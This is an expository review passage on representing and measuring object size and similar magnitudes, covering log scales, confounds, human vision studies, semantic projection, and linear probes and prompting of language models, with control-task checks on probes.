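If a mouse weighs 0.02 kg, a dog 20 kg and an elephant 5,000 kg, the mouse and dog differ by 19.98 kg and the dog and elephant by 4,980 kg. In kilograms, the mouse and dog are practically the same by comparison. The base-10 logarithms of the three weights are −1.7, 1.3 and 3.7. On this scale the first gap is 3.0 and the second is 2.4, so the mouse and dog are the more different pair.

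The choice between raw values and logarithms can determine whether a probe appears to succeed. If a probe predicts 100 kg for the mouse, 100 kg for the dog and 5,000 kg for the elephant, its R² is 0.999 in kilograms but 0.03 when the same predictions are scored on a log scale. In kilograms, the elephant accounts for nearly all the variation, so an error of about 100 kg on the mouse barely lowers the score. A probe can therefore score well on raw values by recognising only the few heaviest objects, which is one reason to prefer logarithms for properties that span several orders of magnitude.

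Whether "size" means length or weight also matters less with logarithms. Among objects with the same shape and density, weight is proportional to the cube of length. The logarithm of weight is then three times the logarithm of length plus a constant, so a linear probe can predict one as well as the other.

People's judgements of object size tend to follow a logarithmic scale. Konkle and Oliva had six observers sort pictures of 100 objects, from a paper clip to the Eiffel Tower, into eight groups by real-world size. The logarithm of measured size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the objects' ranks. But people's judgements also depend on the scale they are given. In Paivio's 1-to-9 ratings, the dog is closer to the mouse than to the elephant, whereas by the logarithm of weight it is closer to the elephant, so we can't assume that people's ratings are logarithmic.

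A logarithm isn't suitable for every property. Temperatures in degrees Celsius can be zero or negative, and those values have no logarithm. In kelvin, the everyday range is so narrow that taking logarithms changes little. Spearman's rank correlation is the same for raw and logarithmic values, but it ignores the spacing between values, which a test of magnitude needs. An experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, or report results on both scales. The scale chosen for the reference values doesn't determine how a language model spaces its own codes.

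### Confounds and the choice of objects

A confound is another property that varies along with the one being tested, so that a probe can predict size without the model representing size. Four are especially likely with object names:

- Kind of object: most vehicles are bigger than most tools, so a probe can do well by telling vehicles from tools.
- Animacy: if the small objects are mostly animals and the large ones mostly buildings, a probe needs only to tell living things from artefacts.
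- Word frequency: if the large objects have common names and the small ones have rare names, the probe may pick up how often the model has met each word. Rare names also tend to break into more tokens.
- Figurative and ambiguous words: a "big cheese" is an important person, and "big fish" and "big wheel" have similar uses, so a word's association with "big" may have nothing to do with physical size. Names such as "bat" and "crane" cover things of very different sizes.

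In a badly chosen set, the small objects might be a mouse, a vole and a frog, all about 10 cm long, and the large ones a van and a hearse of about 6 m and a bus of about 12 m. A probe that detects only whether an object is alive, not how big it is, can still reach an R² of 0.99 for the logarithm of length by predicting the average for each group.

A better set has animals and artefacts at every size, and a common and a rarer name in each cell:

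| Rough length | Animals | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | mouse, vole | cup, stapler |
| 1 m | dog, lynx | chair, lectern |
| 6 m | elephant, orca | van, hearse |

Both columns now contain the same range of sizes, so knowing whether something is alive doesn't help predict its size, and the same probe has an R² of 0. Knowing which names are common doesn't help either. A real study needs many more objects but can follow the same plan. The simplest way to handle figurative and ambiguous names is to leave them out or supply a context that settles the meaning.

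Some confounds are harder to remove. Across 720 kinds of object, Stoinski and colleagues found that larger things tend to be heavier, harder and more difficult to move or handle. Exceptions such as a tent, which is large and light, and an anvil, which is small and heavy, help separate these properties, but the number of exceptions is limited. Statistical controls on the probe can reduce some of the remaining confounding, but they can't make up for a set with no large animals.

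Splitting the objects into one set for fitting the probe and another for testing it also needs care. In the crowd-labelled comparisons that Elazar and colleagues examined, about 95 per cent of the test questions contained an object that also appeared in the training questions. A model could be trained on the facts that a person is heavier than a fox and a fox is heavier than a goose, then tested on the person and the goose. When Elazar and colleagues removed these overlaps, the accuracy of existing models fell from 76 to about 70 per cent.

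### Real-world size in human vision

A related problem arises in human vision, because the size of an object's image on the retina depends on how far away the object is. A toy car held close to the eye can produce as large an image as a real car down the street. Psychologists therefore distinguish retinal size from real-world size, which the viewer has to infer or remember.

People seem to use real-world size even when nobody asks about it. Konkle and Oliva asked 64 people to draw 16 named objects, from a paper clip to a lighthouse, on small, medium or large paper, without mentioning size in the instructions. Drawn size increased steadily with the object's size rank, and so roughly with the logarithm of its real size. People with larger paper drew everything larger, so each object took up about the same share of the page. Konkle and Oliva call this preferred size relative to the page the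 canonical visual size.

In a second kind of experiment, people see pictures of two objects and judge which is larger on the screen. They answer faster when that object is also larger in real life. *Automaticity of Conceptual Magnitude* questions whether Konkle and Oliva's version of this experiment shows that people process real-world size automatically. Participants waited five seconds after a mistake and 0.9 seconds after a correct answer, and this difference could have made them unusually alert to conflicts between the two sizes.

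Pictures of large and small objects also differ in shape and texture, so these results could reflect appearance alone. To control for this, Firestone and Boger (2025), in *Controlling for everything*, generated images that look like one thing upright and another upside down, such as a rabbit and an elephant. Rotating the image changes the real-world size of what people see but leaves the pixels otherwise the same. The effect on judgements of screen size remained, as did people's preference for larger views of larger objects. However, the faster search reported earlier for targets whose real-world size differs from that of the objects around them was not reproduced. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to keep the object's name and change its size through the context, as in "toy elephant" and "wild elephant".

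Lu and Golomb (2025), in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, looked for information about objects' real-world size in brain activity. They used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp from ten people, who saw each of 200 photographs 80 times. For every pair of photographs and every hundredth of a second, they trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which of the two a person was seeing. They used the classifier's accuracy as the distance between the brain's responses to the two photographs.

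Lu and Golomb then compared these distances with differences in real-world size, retinal size and depth (how far away the object appears to be). They tested each property while holding the other two constant, because the three are correlated. The match with depth peaked about 87 milliseconds after the picture appeared, followed by retinal size at 138 milliseconds and real-world size at 206. The late peak for real-world size suggests that the brain may draw on knowledge of what the object is.

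The same comparison gave similar results in artificial networks. Lu and Golomb tested ResNet, which was trained on labelled images, and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. In both, real-world size dominated the late layers, while depth and retinal size were present in the early ones. They also tested Word2Vec, using only the objects' names. The distances between its vectors had a correlation of 0.19 with differences in real-world size. Its correlations with retinal size and depth were close to zero, as expected without the photographs.

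A correlation of 0.19 is weak, and some of it may come from animacy, weight or kind of object, which the comparison did not hold constant. The measure of depth is also doubtful. Lu and Golomb calculated it by dividing the size rating by the size in the picture, and they acknowledge that it is only a proxy. The ratings follow a roughly logarithmic scale, on which a subway train scores only about four times as high as a grain of sand, so dividing them by a length in pixels can't give a value proportional to distance.

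Earlier fMRI studies had divided the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects into zones for large objects, small objects and animals of any size. Stoinski and colleagues tested this map using scans of three people who each saw 8,640 photographs of 720 kinds of object. They confirmed much of it, but found that large and small animals also produced different responses. They also compared size with 14 other properties, and none of the 15 was dominant everywhere. In two areas known to respond more to large objects, how easily an object can be moved explained slightly more of the response than its size did. So even in the brain, it is hard to separate a code for size from codes for properties that go with size.

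### A size axis in image-recognition networks

Huang and colleagues looked for a single direction for size in the image-recognition network AlexNet. They ran 50,000 photographs through the network and used principal components analysis to reduce one layer's responses to 50 axes. They tested the axes on Konkle and Oliva's 100 objects by removing one axis at a time. Only removing the second axis significantly weakened the network's coding of size.

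The logarithm of real-world size fit positions along this axis better than any other function they tried (R² = 0.48). When they grouped the objects into eight size ranks and averaged the responses within each, the similarities between ranks correlated at 0.96 with those of an ideal size code. We can infer little about single objects from the higher figure, because averaging removes most of the differences between objects of similar size.

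AlexNet makes some use of the axis, since removing it reduced the share of photographs the network named correctly from 52.6 to 48.5 per cent. An untrained AlexNet had no such axis, so the network must have learned it from images. The axis still tracked size when the pictures were plain silhouettes or shapeless patches of texture, but not when the pixels were scrambled, so the network could use either shape or texture.

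However, the axis did not reliably distinguish large animals from small ones. It therefore fails the test of transfer between artefacts and animals, and is better described as a code for the size of artefacts. Testing only artefacts would not have revealed this.

### Body size as a boundary

Size also determines what people can do with an object, and this may change suddenly at a particular size. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, asked 528 people which of 14 actions, such as grasping and sitting, various objects make possible. They described each of 24 objects by the percentage of people who chose each action, then compared objects of neighbouring size ranks. Neighbouring ranks were very similar among smaller objects and among larger ones, but the similarity dropped to around zero between the ranks averaging 77 cm and 146 cm. This boundary,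 at roughly one metre, is within the range of human body size.

Other participants imagined that they were the size of a cat or an elephant. The boundary moved to smaller objects for those who imagined being cat-sized. It seemed to move to larger objects for those who imagined being elephant-sized, but that shift was not statistically significant.

Feng and colleagues asked language models the same questions, using the objects' names. GPT-4 showed a drop in similarity at the same place as people did, though a smaller one, and GPT-3.5 showed a drop that just missed statistical significance. Two older and smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no clear boundary. BERT and GPT-2 had to fill in a missing word, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered direct questions, so the format may partly explain the difference. The study examined only the models' answers, which can't show whether any of them held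 a value for size.

The boundary could also reflect the kind of object, since things people can grasp are often tools and containers, while things they can sit or stand on are often furniture or vehicles. If a language model's hidden states fell into two groups divided at about one metre, they might therefore reflect the objects' use or kind rather than their size. Checking whether the hidden states also order objects by size within each group can separate these possibilities, provided the set has many objects on each side of one metre.

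## Reading object properties out of word vectors and hidden states

Once an experimenter has a property, a set of objects and reference values, they need to turn each object's vector into a number. Researchers have done this by drawing a line between words for opposite ends of the property, and by fitting a probe to the reference values. They have also asked models directly which of two objects has more of the property, without using the vectors.

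### Semantic projection

Semantic projection needs only the vectors for some ordinary words. The experimenter averages the vectors for words such as "small" and "tiny", averages those for words such as "large" and "huge", and takes the vector *d* that runs from the first average to the second. A word with vector *w* then gets a score for its position along that line:

*s = w·d / |d|*

Here |*d*| is the length of *d*. In an invented two-dimensional space where *d* = (3, 4), |*d*| is 5. A mouse at (1, 1) scores (3 × 1 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.4, a dog at (2, 2) scores 2.8, and an elephant at (5, 5) scores 7.

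A bus at (9, 2) also scores 7, even though it is 5 units away from the elephant, because the two differ only at right angles to *d*. The method can therefore separate one property from overall similarity, which combines all properties. Dolphins and alligators, for instance, are alike in size but not in how dangerous they are.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tried this on GloVe vectors learned from about 42 billion words of web text. They used three words for each end of a property, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". Their nine categories included animals, clothing, professions, sports and world cities, and their 17 properties included size, weight, speed, temperature, danger and intelligence. Only some pairings of category and property make sense (size doesn't apply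 to sports, for example), and they used 52. For each pairing, 25 people rated every item on a slider labelled with the same opposing words.

The median correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 pairings exceeded 0.5. Projection put a median of 65 per cent of item pairs in the same order as people did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After adjusting for disagreement among the raters, Grand and colleagues put the median correlation at 0.52, so projection captured about 27 per cent of the variation that any method could have captured.

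Correlations varied widely around the median. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. The method recovered size for animals and mythological creatures. It recovered danger and gender for every category that Grand and colleagues paired them with, but intelligence for only some. The fit was only weakly related to how well the raters agreed, so unreliable ratings don't explain most of the failures. Grand and colleagues suggest that people may write about some properties too rarely, or in too many different words, for the vectors to capture them.

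The method's large advantage over a probe is that it is not fitted to the ratings, so a correlation of 0.5 here is more informative than the same figure from a loosely controlled probe. The word-association problem still applies. "Whale" may score high only because writers often put "huge" near it, and a few such words could produce the whole correlation even if the animals of intermediate size were in no particular order.

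To check how much the fit depended on extreme items, Grand and colleagues took the 32 pairings with significant results and removed the items with the most extreme ratings, two at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Agreement among the raters also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, because people are less sure about middling items. The two declines did not differ significantly, but the correlation fell nearly three times as much as the agreement, so the extreme items probably accounted for some of the fit, though they did not account for all of it.

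Projection also needs words from both ends of the scale. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto the "large" words alone, or the "small" words alone, the median correlation dropped to 0.06. The invented space shows how this can happen. If "small" is at (6, −3) and "large" is at (9, 1), the difference is still (3, 4), but both words have a high first coordinate that has nothing to do with size. Projected onto "large" alone, the bus scores 9.2 and the elephant 5.5, because the bus also has a high first coordinate. Subtracting "small" from "large" removes what the two words have in common.

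GloVe has only an approximate direction for size, because different pairs of size adjectives give different lines. Each property had nine possible lines, one for each pairing of a low word with a high word, and a typical line made an angle of almost 60 degrees with the average of the other eight. Lines for different properties were nearly at right angles to each other, so the size lines do resemble one another.

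These results also don't show that objects of different kinds can be compared on the same line. Grand and colleagues used the same size line for animals and for mythological creatures, but they computed each correlation within a single category, and the raters saw one category at a time. A line that ordered animals and buildings correctly within each category could still put the largest animals above the smallest buildings or far below them.

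Models that use context did no better. The median correlation was 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo, an older contextual model, compared with 0.41 for FastText and 0.33 for Word2Vec, two other kinds of static vector.

### Fitting a probe to measured quantities

Projection can miss a property if the vectors encode it in a direction unrelated to the adjectives. A probe can find such a direction because it is trained on the objects themselves. Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, fitted linear probes for length, weight and price, using values that Elazar and colleagues had mined from web pages.

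They put each object into a short sentence, such as "The X is heavy" for weight or "The X is big" for length. For BERT, they took the vector at a special token at the start of the input. This token can gather information from the whole sentence because attention in BERT reaches words on both sides. For Word2Vec, they averaged the vectors of the words in the object's name. Changing the sentence, even from "big" to "small", made little difference.

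Because a word can cover things of very different sizes, Zhang and colleagues kept the whole distribution of mined values for each object and divided it into 12 logarithmically spaced buckets. One probe used regression to predict the logarithm of the object's median value. The other, a classifier, computed a separate weighted sum for each bucket and converted the 12 sums into probabilities.

This is how often the classifier picked the right bucket for objects it was not trained on. The baseline always guesses from the average distribution. The rough ceiling is how often a random draw from an object's own mined values lands in its most common bucket.

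| Property | Baseline | Word2Vec | ELMo | BERT | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24% | 30% | 43% | 42% | 57% |
| Weight | 15% | 26% | 36% | 33% | 54% |
| Price | 24% | 26% | 37% | 33% | 48% |
| Weight, animals only | 30% | 33% | 43% | 41% | not given |

BERT scores about halfway between the baseline and the ceiling for length and weight, and somewhat lower for price. Both models that read words in context clearly outperform Word2Vec, even though the task gives them almost no context. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the vectors carry a significant amount of information about scale, but much less than common sense requires.

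In the last row, accuracy on weight rose when the probe dealt only with animals, but BERT's lead over the baseline shrank from 18 points to 11. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the narrower domain, in which "crane" can only mean the bird. But the baseline also doubled, from 15 to 30 per cent, because animals vary less in weight than objects in general.

The point is clearer with a second measure, earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability a prediction puts in the wrong buckets and how many buckets away it is. Lower scores are better. For weight across the full set of objects, BERT scored 0.062 and the baseline 0.076. Among animals, BERT scored 0.058 and the baseline 0.059. By this measure, BERT's vectors added almost nothing when all the objects were animals, which suggests that much of BERT's success on the full set came from recognising what kind of thing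 an object is.

#### Does the classifier find a scale or a set of categories?

The classifier treats its 12 buckets as unrelated labels, so it could be equally accurate whether the hidden state has a separate direction for each order of magnitude or a single graded direction. To see how a single direction could be enough, suppose the hidden state contains one number *x* that rises with size, and the weighted sums for three buckets are *x* − 0.5, 2*x* − 2 and 3*x* − 4.5. The classifier picks the bucket with the largest sum. When *x* is 1.9, the sums are 1.4, 1.8 and 1.2, so it picks the second bucket. When *x* is 2.8, they are 2.3, 3.6 and 3.9, so it picks the third.

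The regression is a better test for a graded direction, because it has to find one direction along which size rises. With BERT's vectors, its predictions fell in the correct bucket for 24 per cent of lengths, 22 per cent of weights and 19 per cent of prices, and only the figure for weight beat the baseline. This looks like evidence against a graded direction, but the mined values may partly explain the low accuracy. For example, the lengths for "runner" have two peaks, one for strips of carpet or cloth and one for race distances, and a median between them describes neither.

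Zhang and colleagues also tested probes fitted to the mined values on comparisons that people had labelled, such as whether a person is heavier than a fox. Here the regression did better than the classifier, reversing their earlier ranking. The regression was right for 71 per cent of the comparisons with BERT's vectors and 74 per cent with Word2Vec's, while the classifier was right for 49 and 38 per cent. One likely reason is that the classifier can't order two objects that fall in the same bucket. Using the mined medians directly, without a language model, gave 77 per cent, so the regression was close to the best that its reference values allowed.

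The regression probe therefore recovered the order of objects fairly well but their actual values poorly. Its training data probably included some of the objects in these comparisons, since the mined collection covers common nouns. A static vector also did as well as BERT, so it is unclear how much of what a probe finds in a language model comes from word co-occurrence alone.

#### Where the sizes may come from

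Zhang and colleagues also suggested that a model could learn the sizes of things by transferring magnitude from numbers to the nouns near them during training. BERT receives a number as a string of digits and has to learn that the first digit of 5,000 matters more than the last. They trained a version called NumBERT on text with every number in scientific notation, where the exponent gives the order of magnitude directly. For example, 314.1 became its digits followed by a marker and the exponent 2.

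NumBERT's predictions were closer than BERT's by earth mover's distance for all three properties, and its regression probe reached 76 per cent on the labelled comparisons. It was slightly less accurate than BERT at picking the exact bucket. The improvement supports the idea that models learn something about objects from numerals in text, though changing the notation affected only how well the models did, and most of the gap remained.

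BERT-base has 110 million parameters and is now a historical model. Its weak scores say little about what later and much larger models hold.

### Places and dates

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark applied linear probes to the Llama 2 models to predict latitude, longitude and dates. Anyone can look up the correct values for these, so the doubts about mined weights and lengths don't apply. However, the results concern named places and moments in time, not the size of objects.

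*AdaptiveK* (2025), a later paper on interpreting language models, summarizes their findings. Linear probes recovered both space and time, and the result held when the prompt changed. The representations were shared across different kinds of entity, and particular neurons encoded them.

Of these findings, sharing across kinds of entity bears most on whether models represent properties as magnitudes, because it is a version of the transfer test that Grand and colleagues did not run. Later work has made the maps of places look less certain, because of the cues in place names that *How High Is 0.6?* describes.

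### Asking the model to compare

Prompting a model to compare objects is the simplest approach, and the only one available when the model's makers don't release its hidden states. However, correct answers don't show how the model represents size.

*oLMpics* asked models to choose between "larger" and "smaller" for pairs of objects. It also included a cleaner test with numerals, in which the model had to compare ages, such as whether a 21-year-old is younger or older than a 35-year-old. RoBERTa-large was right 98 per cent of the time without extra training, while BERT-large scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

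RoBERTa-large compared ages almost perfectly between 15 and 105 but failed badly outside that range. It could also handle birth years from 1920 to 2000. A general representation of numbers would not stop working at 105, so the model seems to have learned to order the particular numbers people use for ages. A representation of object size could be limited in the same way, working well for household objects and badly for bacteria and planets.

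In *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) tested language models on 12,000 questions they wrote about the relative sizes of 92 things, from a proton to the universe. Half were yes-or-no questions ("Is A bigger than B?") and half asked which of the two was bigger or smaller. GPT-3.5 answered 69 per cent of the yes-or-no questions and 73 per cent of the others correctly. GPT-3 answered 52 and 69 per cent correctly.

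These scores are low for a set whose sizes span more than 40 orders of magnitude. Many pairs must be far apart, so coarse categories would be enough to answer a large share of the questions. The form of the question partly explains the low scores. Shu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 tended to give the wrong "yes" or "no" and then a correct explanation. When they first had GPT-3 write a sentence about the size of each thing and added those sentences to the prompt, accuracy on the "which" questions rose from 69 to 76 per cent for GPT-3 and from 73 to 83 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3 evidently held information about size that it didn't use when asked directly.

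GPT-3.5 was about 90 per cent accurate when the prompt gave the exact sizes. Swapping the two sizes lowered its accuracy to 38 per cent on the yes-or-no questions and 29 per cent on the others. Its answers mostly matched the stated sizes, even when these contradicted what it would otherwise have answered. A prompt meant to measure a model's knowledge of size therefore has to leave out hints.

Models have improved much since then. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, report results from prompting two OpenAI models to compare physical objects. GPT-4o was right on 92 per cent of the size comparisons and 86 per cent of the height comparisons, and GPT-4.1 was right on 98 and 97 per cent. The objects differ from POSQA's, so the improvement can't be measured exactly, but a model that makes almost no mistakes on size can't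 be making many when the objects are close in size.

The models did much worse on weight than on size. GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 64.5. Such a large gap in ability seems unlikely, since bigger things are usually heavier. Every other method in the study also did poorly on weight, scoring 62 per cent or less, so the problem may lie in the choice of objects or the reference weights.

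### Big and small words inside newer models

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, looked for semantic size in the internal vectors of models such as Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen. Semantic size is how big people judge a word's meaning to be. It covers abstract words as well as objects, so "love" counts as big and "hush" as small.

They took their reference values from the Glasgow Norms, in which people rated 5,553 English words. On the 7-point size scale, they counted words above 5 as big and words below 3 as small. This gave 256 concrete and 128 abstract words, with each group split evenly between big and small. For each word, they recorded the output at the last token of every attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within each layer's attention. They then fitted a separate linear classifier to each head. This differs slightly from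 probing the hidden state, because a head's output is only what one unit adds to the running total.

For concrete words, accuracy ranged from 51 per cent for Mistral to 75 per cent for Qwen, where chance was 50 per cent. Every model did worse on abstract words, and the best reached 64 per cent.

Accuracy may understate how much information about size the vectors contain. Yao and colleagues also report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen big word higher than a randomly chosen small one. The text-only models reached between 76 and 85 per cent on this measure for concrete words. Llama 3 had the highest figure, 85 per cent, but its accuracy was only 59 per cent. The two measures can differ when a classifier orders words well but puts its cut-off in the wrong place. If two small words score 0.6 and 0.7 and two big words score 0.8 and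 0.9, a cut-off of 0.5 labels all four big and is right half the time, although the order is perfect.

The choice of measure also affects the study's main conclusion, that training on images as well as text improves a model's grasp of semantic size. Yao and colleagues compared seven text-only models with multimodal relatives. For concrete words, the multimodal version had higher accuracy in six of the seven pairs but a higher area under the curve in only four, and in the Llama 3 pair its area under the curve was 8 points lower. Some accuracy gains are also tiny. One of the Vicuna models gained 0.4 points, but with 30 per cent of the 256 concrete words held out for testing, a single word changes accuracy by about 1.3 points. The benefit of images looks unproven on this evidence.

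The study's more basic limitation as evidence about magnitudes is that it left out words in the middle of the size range. The classifiers only had to separate clearly big things from clearly small ones, and a representation with just two categories would be enough for that. The big and small words may also differ in other ways. Yao and colleagues note that semantic size correlates with emotional arousal, so a classifier could be picking up arousal rather than size in words like "love".

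In a separate test, Yao and colleagues asked models and 74 people to complete metaphors, for example by choosing whether "to roar" is most like a big, a middling or a small object. People chose the big object for big abstract words 49 per cent of the time and the small object for small abstract words 41 per cent of the time, where chance is 33 per cent. GPT-4o's figures were 50 and 43 per cent. GPT-3.5, which the researchers class as text-only, matched sizes at least as often, at 50 and 49 per cent, while one Vicuna model showed no such tendency.

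Other recent probes have dealt with properties that don't come in amounts. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) describes linear probes that classify the colours and shapes of objects from the hidden states of InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model. The objects appeared in the examples given to the model, so the probes measured information drawn from those examples, not information the model had stored about a named object. Neither these probes nor those of Yao and colleagues predicted a graded size, weight or temperature.

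### Describing a prototype

Kumar and colleagues did produce graded values, using a method that combines features of projection and probing. They wanted to extract what the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors calls a conceptual space, in which each thing is a point and the dimensions are perceptual properties such as sweetness.

They were wary of defining a direction from a few example words. If "banana" is the only example of a sweet food, the direction may capture yellowness as much as sweetness. They instead had the model encode a description of an ideal case, and scored each food by how well its vector matched:

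*score = vector for "food item banana" · vector for "a very sweet food"*

To get a vector from an ordinary language model, they used a prompt asking for a one-word description of the term and recorded the encoding of the last token. They scaled every vector to the same length so that only direction mattered.

On its own, this method barely worked. Kumar and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human ratings of 590 foods on six taste dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 put 53.5 per cent of pairs in the right order. They attribute this to descriptions such as "a very sweet food" occupying a different part of the space from the names of actual foods. The failure also resembles what happened when Grand and colleagues used only one end of a scale. Descriptions of a very sweet food and a very bland one have much in common, and the score does not subtract what they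 share.

Kumar and colleagues improved the results by training the model a little further. They had GPT-4o list seven examples for each of 123 properties, such as the Nile and the Amazon for "long river", along with contrasting properties such as "short river". The training moved each description towards the average of its examples and away from its contrasts. This alone raised Llama 3's average on taste to 72.4 per cent. Adding human rankings from other domains (rocks, smells and music) made almost no difference.

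This extra training changes the vectors, so the 72.4 per cent result is for a modified Llama 3. The model probably already contained information about how sweet hundreds of foods are, and the training lined it up with the descriptions. It is unlikely to have learned this from the training, because the examples covered too few things and the training used none of the taste ratings.

Direct questions that Kumar and colleagues put to the same model also failed at first. Llama 3 was given a few worked examples and asked which of two foods was sweeter, saltier and so on, and it was right 51 per cent of the time. After training on rankings from other domains, it was right 69 per cent of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the method missed information the model contains, whether the experimenter reads its vectors or its answers.

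The prototype method gives each food a position on a scale, which a series of comparisons does not, so Kumar and colleagues could check more than the order of the foods. Predicted and rated sweetness correlated at 0.75. The scores worked best at the ends of the scale. Foods that people rated as not sweet formed a large group at the bottom, and nearly all the sweetest foods scored high, with chestnut purée as an exception.

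The errors were mostly in the middle of the scale. The model put coffee with sugar far too high and cola too low. The word "sugar" may explain the first error, since Kumar and colleagues found in another test that the model relied too heavily on overlapping words. A graded code, unlike a few categories, separates middling values, so these errors weaken the evidence that the correlation of 0.75 provides for a graded code.

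### Which properties come out well

Grand et al. and Kumar et al. both report the percentage of pairs that a read-out orders correctly, so their results are easier to compare. The comparison is still rough because the sets of items differ, and a set is harder to order when it has many pairs that are close in value.

| Property | Items | Vectors | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | First names | GloVe | 87% |
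| Saltiness | Foods | Llama 3, after extra training | 79% |
| Height | Physical objects | Llama 3, after extra training | 78% |
| Sweetness | Foods | Llama 3, after extra training | 78% |
| Size | Physical objects | Llama 3, after extra training | 75% |
| Bitterness | Foods | Llama 3, after extra training | 61% |
| Weight | Physical objects | Llama 3, after extra training | 58% |
| Cost | World cities | GloVe | 47% |
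| Indoors or outdoors | Professions | GloVe | 45% |

Gender has the highest score in the table, but it is the property least like a magnitude, because most first names are clearly male or female. A representation with only two categories would produce nearly the same score. Among properties that come in degrees, size, height and the more common tastes have moderately high scores.

How people write probably explains some of the differences. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Kumar and colleagues give the example that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", which would mislead a model about the usual colour of bananas. This may affect size less, because people do call elephants big. The results for cost show that the kind of object matters as well as the property. Zhang and colleagues' classifier recovered something about the prices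 of goods, while projection failed to recover the cost of cities.

The evidence on temperature is weak for a different reason. Grand and colleagues included temperature among their 17 properties but dropped its pairing with cities, because their raters disagreed too much to provide a standard for scoring the read-out. They dropped the size of clothing for the same reason.

Reading physical properties from vectors is also less accurate than asking a model directly. Kumar and colleagues' best read-out of size from vectors scored 75 per cent, while a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to compare pairs scored 88 and GPT-4.1 scored 98. On taste, where there is no measurement to look up, the two approaches were about level, and the modified Llama 3 did slightly better on average than GPT-4.1. The gap on size may arise partly because the larger models have learned more. It may also arise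 because a model given both names can compute the comparison while processing them, whereas a read-out works only if the vector for a single name already encodes the size.

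## Checking whether a successful probe says anything about the model

A probe's good score is evidence about a language model only if the probe could not have produced it by itself. With hidden states of 4,096 entries and only 26 animals, a probe can almost always fit the animals' sizes exactly, even after the experimenter shuffles the sizes randomly among the animals.

An example with two animals and three-entry vectors shows this. If the mouse is at (1, 0, 2) and the elephant is at (0, 1, 1), the weights (2, 8, 0) give the mouse a size of 2 and the elephant a size of 8, while the weights (8, 2, 0) swap the two sizes. A probe can therefore fit either set of sizes perfectly. Both sets of weights fail on a dog at (1, 1, 0), because they give it a size of 10, larger than either of the other animals.

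Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show the same problem with dates in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They fitted probes with more and more dimensions to the word vectors for 60 years of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, then tested them on 60 other years. Once a probe had as many dimensions as years to fit, its error on the fitted years quickly vanished, while its error on the other years peaked. Ridge regression removed the peak.

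### Held-out items and shuffled labels

Testing on held-out objects detects this kind of overfitting, but a random split only tests new members of familiar groups. If the fitted objects include a car, a van and a lorry, the probe can place a held-out bus by recognising it as a vehicle. Holding out all the vehicles is a harder test. *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (2020) describes such a test of a probe trained to match the vectors for object nouns to pictures of the objects. The match carried over to kinds of object left out of its training, but not when the experimenters permuted the kinds, so that "cat" went with pictures of dogs and "dog" with pictures of trees.

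That permutation is an example of a control task, an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang were studying parts of speech, not magnitudes. Their real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same labels at random, so "dog" might be an adverb everywhere it appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

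On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes differ clearly only on the control task, where even the linear probe's score reflects a great deal of memorisation.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because word identity is easier to read there. Word identity could similarly raise a size probe's accuracy on the early layers of a language model.

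*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor imitation of tasks in natural language, because the best possible model for a control task only memorises labels and guesses the most frequent one for every new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised network instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity is not a clean measure of how much the probe learned on its own.

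The method also needs adapting for object size. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, most words in the test sentences had already appeared in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by memorising them. In a size probe's data, each object usually appears only once, so the probe can't have memorised the held-out objects. With shuffled sizes, its R² on those objects should be around zero or below. Shuffling is still useful for measuring how high a score can be by chance, particularly when there are few objects and the experimenter reports the best of several dozen layers. The experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, for each shuffle.

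Another check is to probe a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT. Many of its layers had directions that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe did better than chance on sentences it had not been fitted to.

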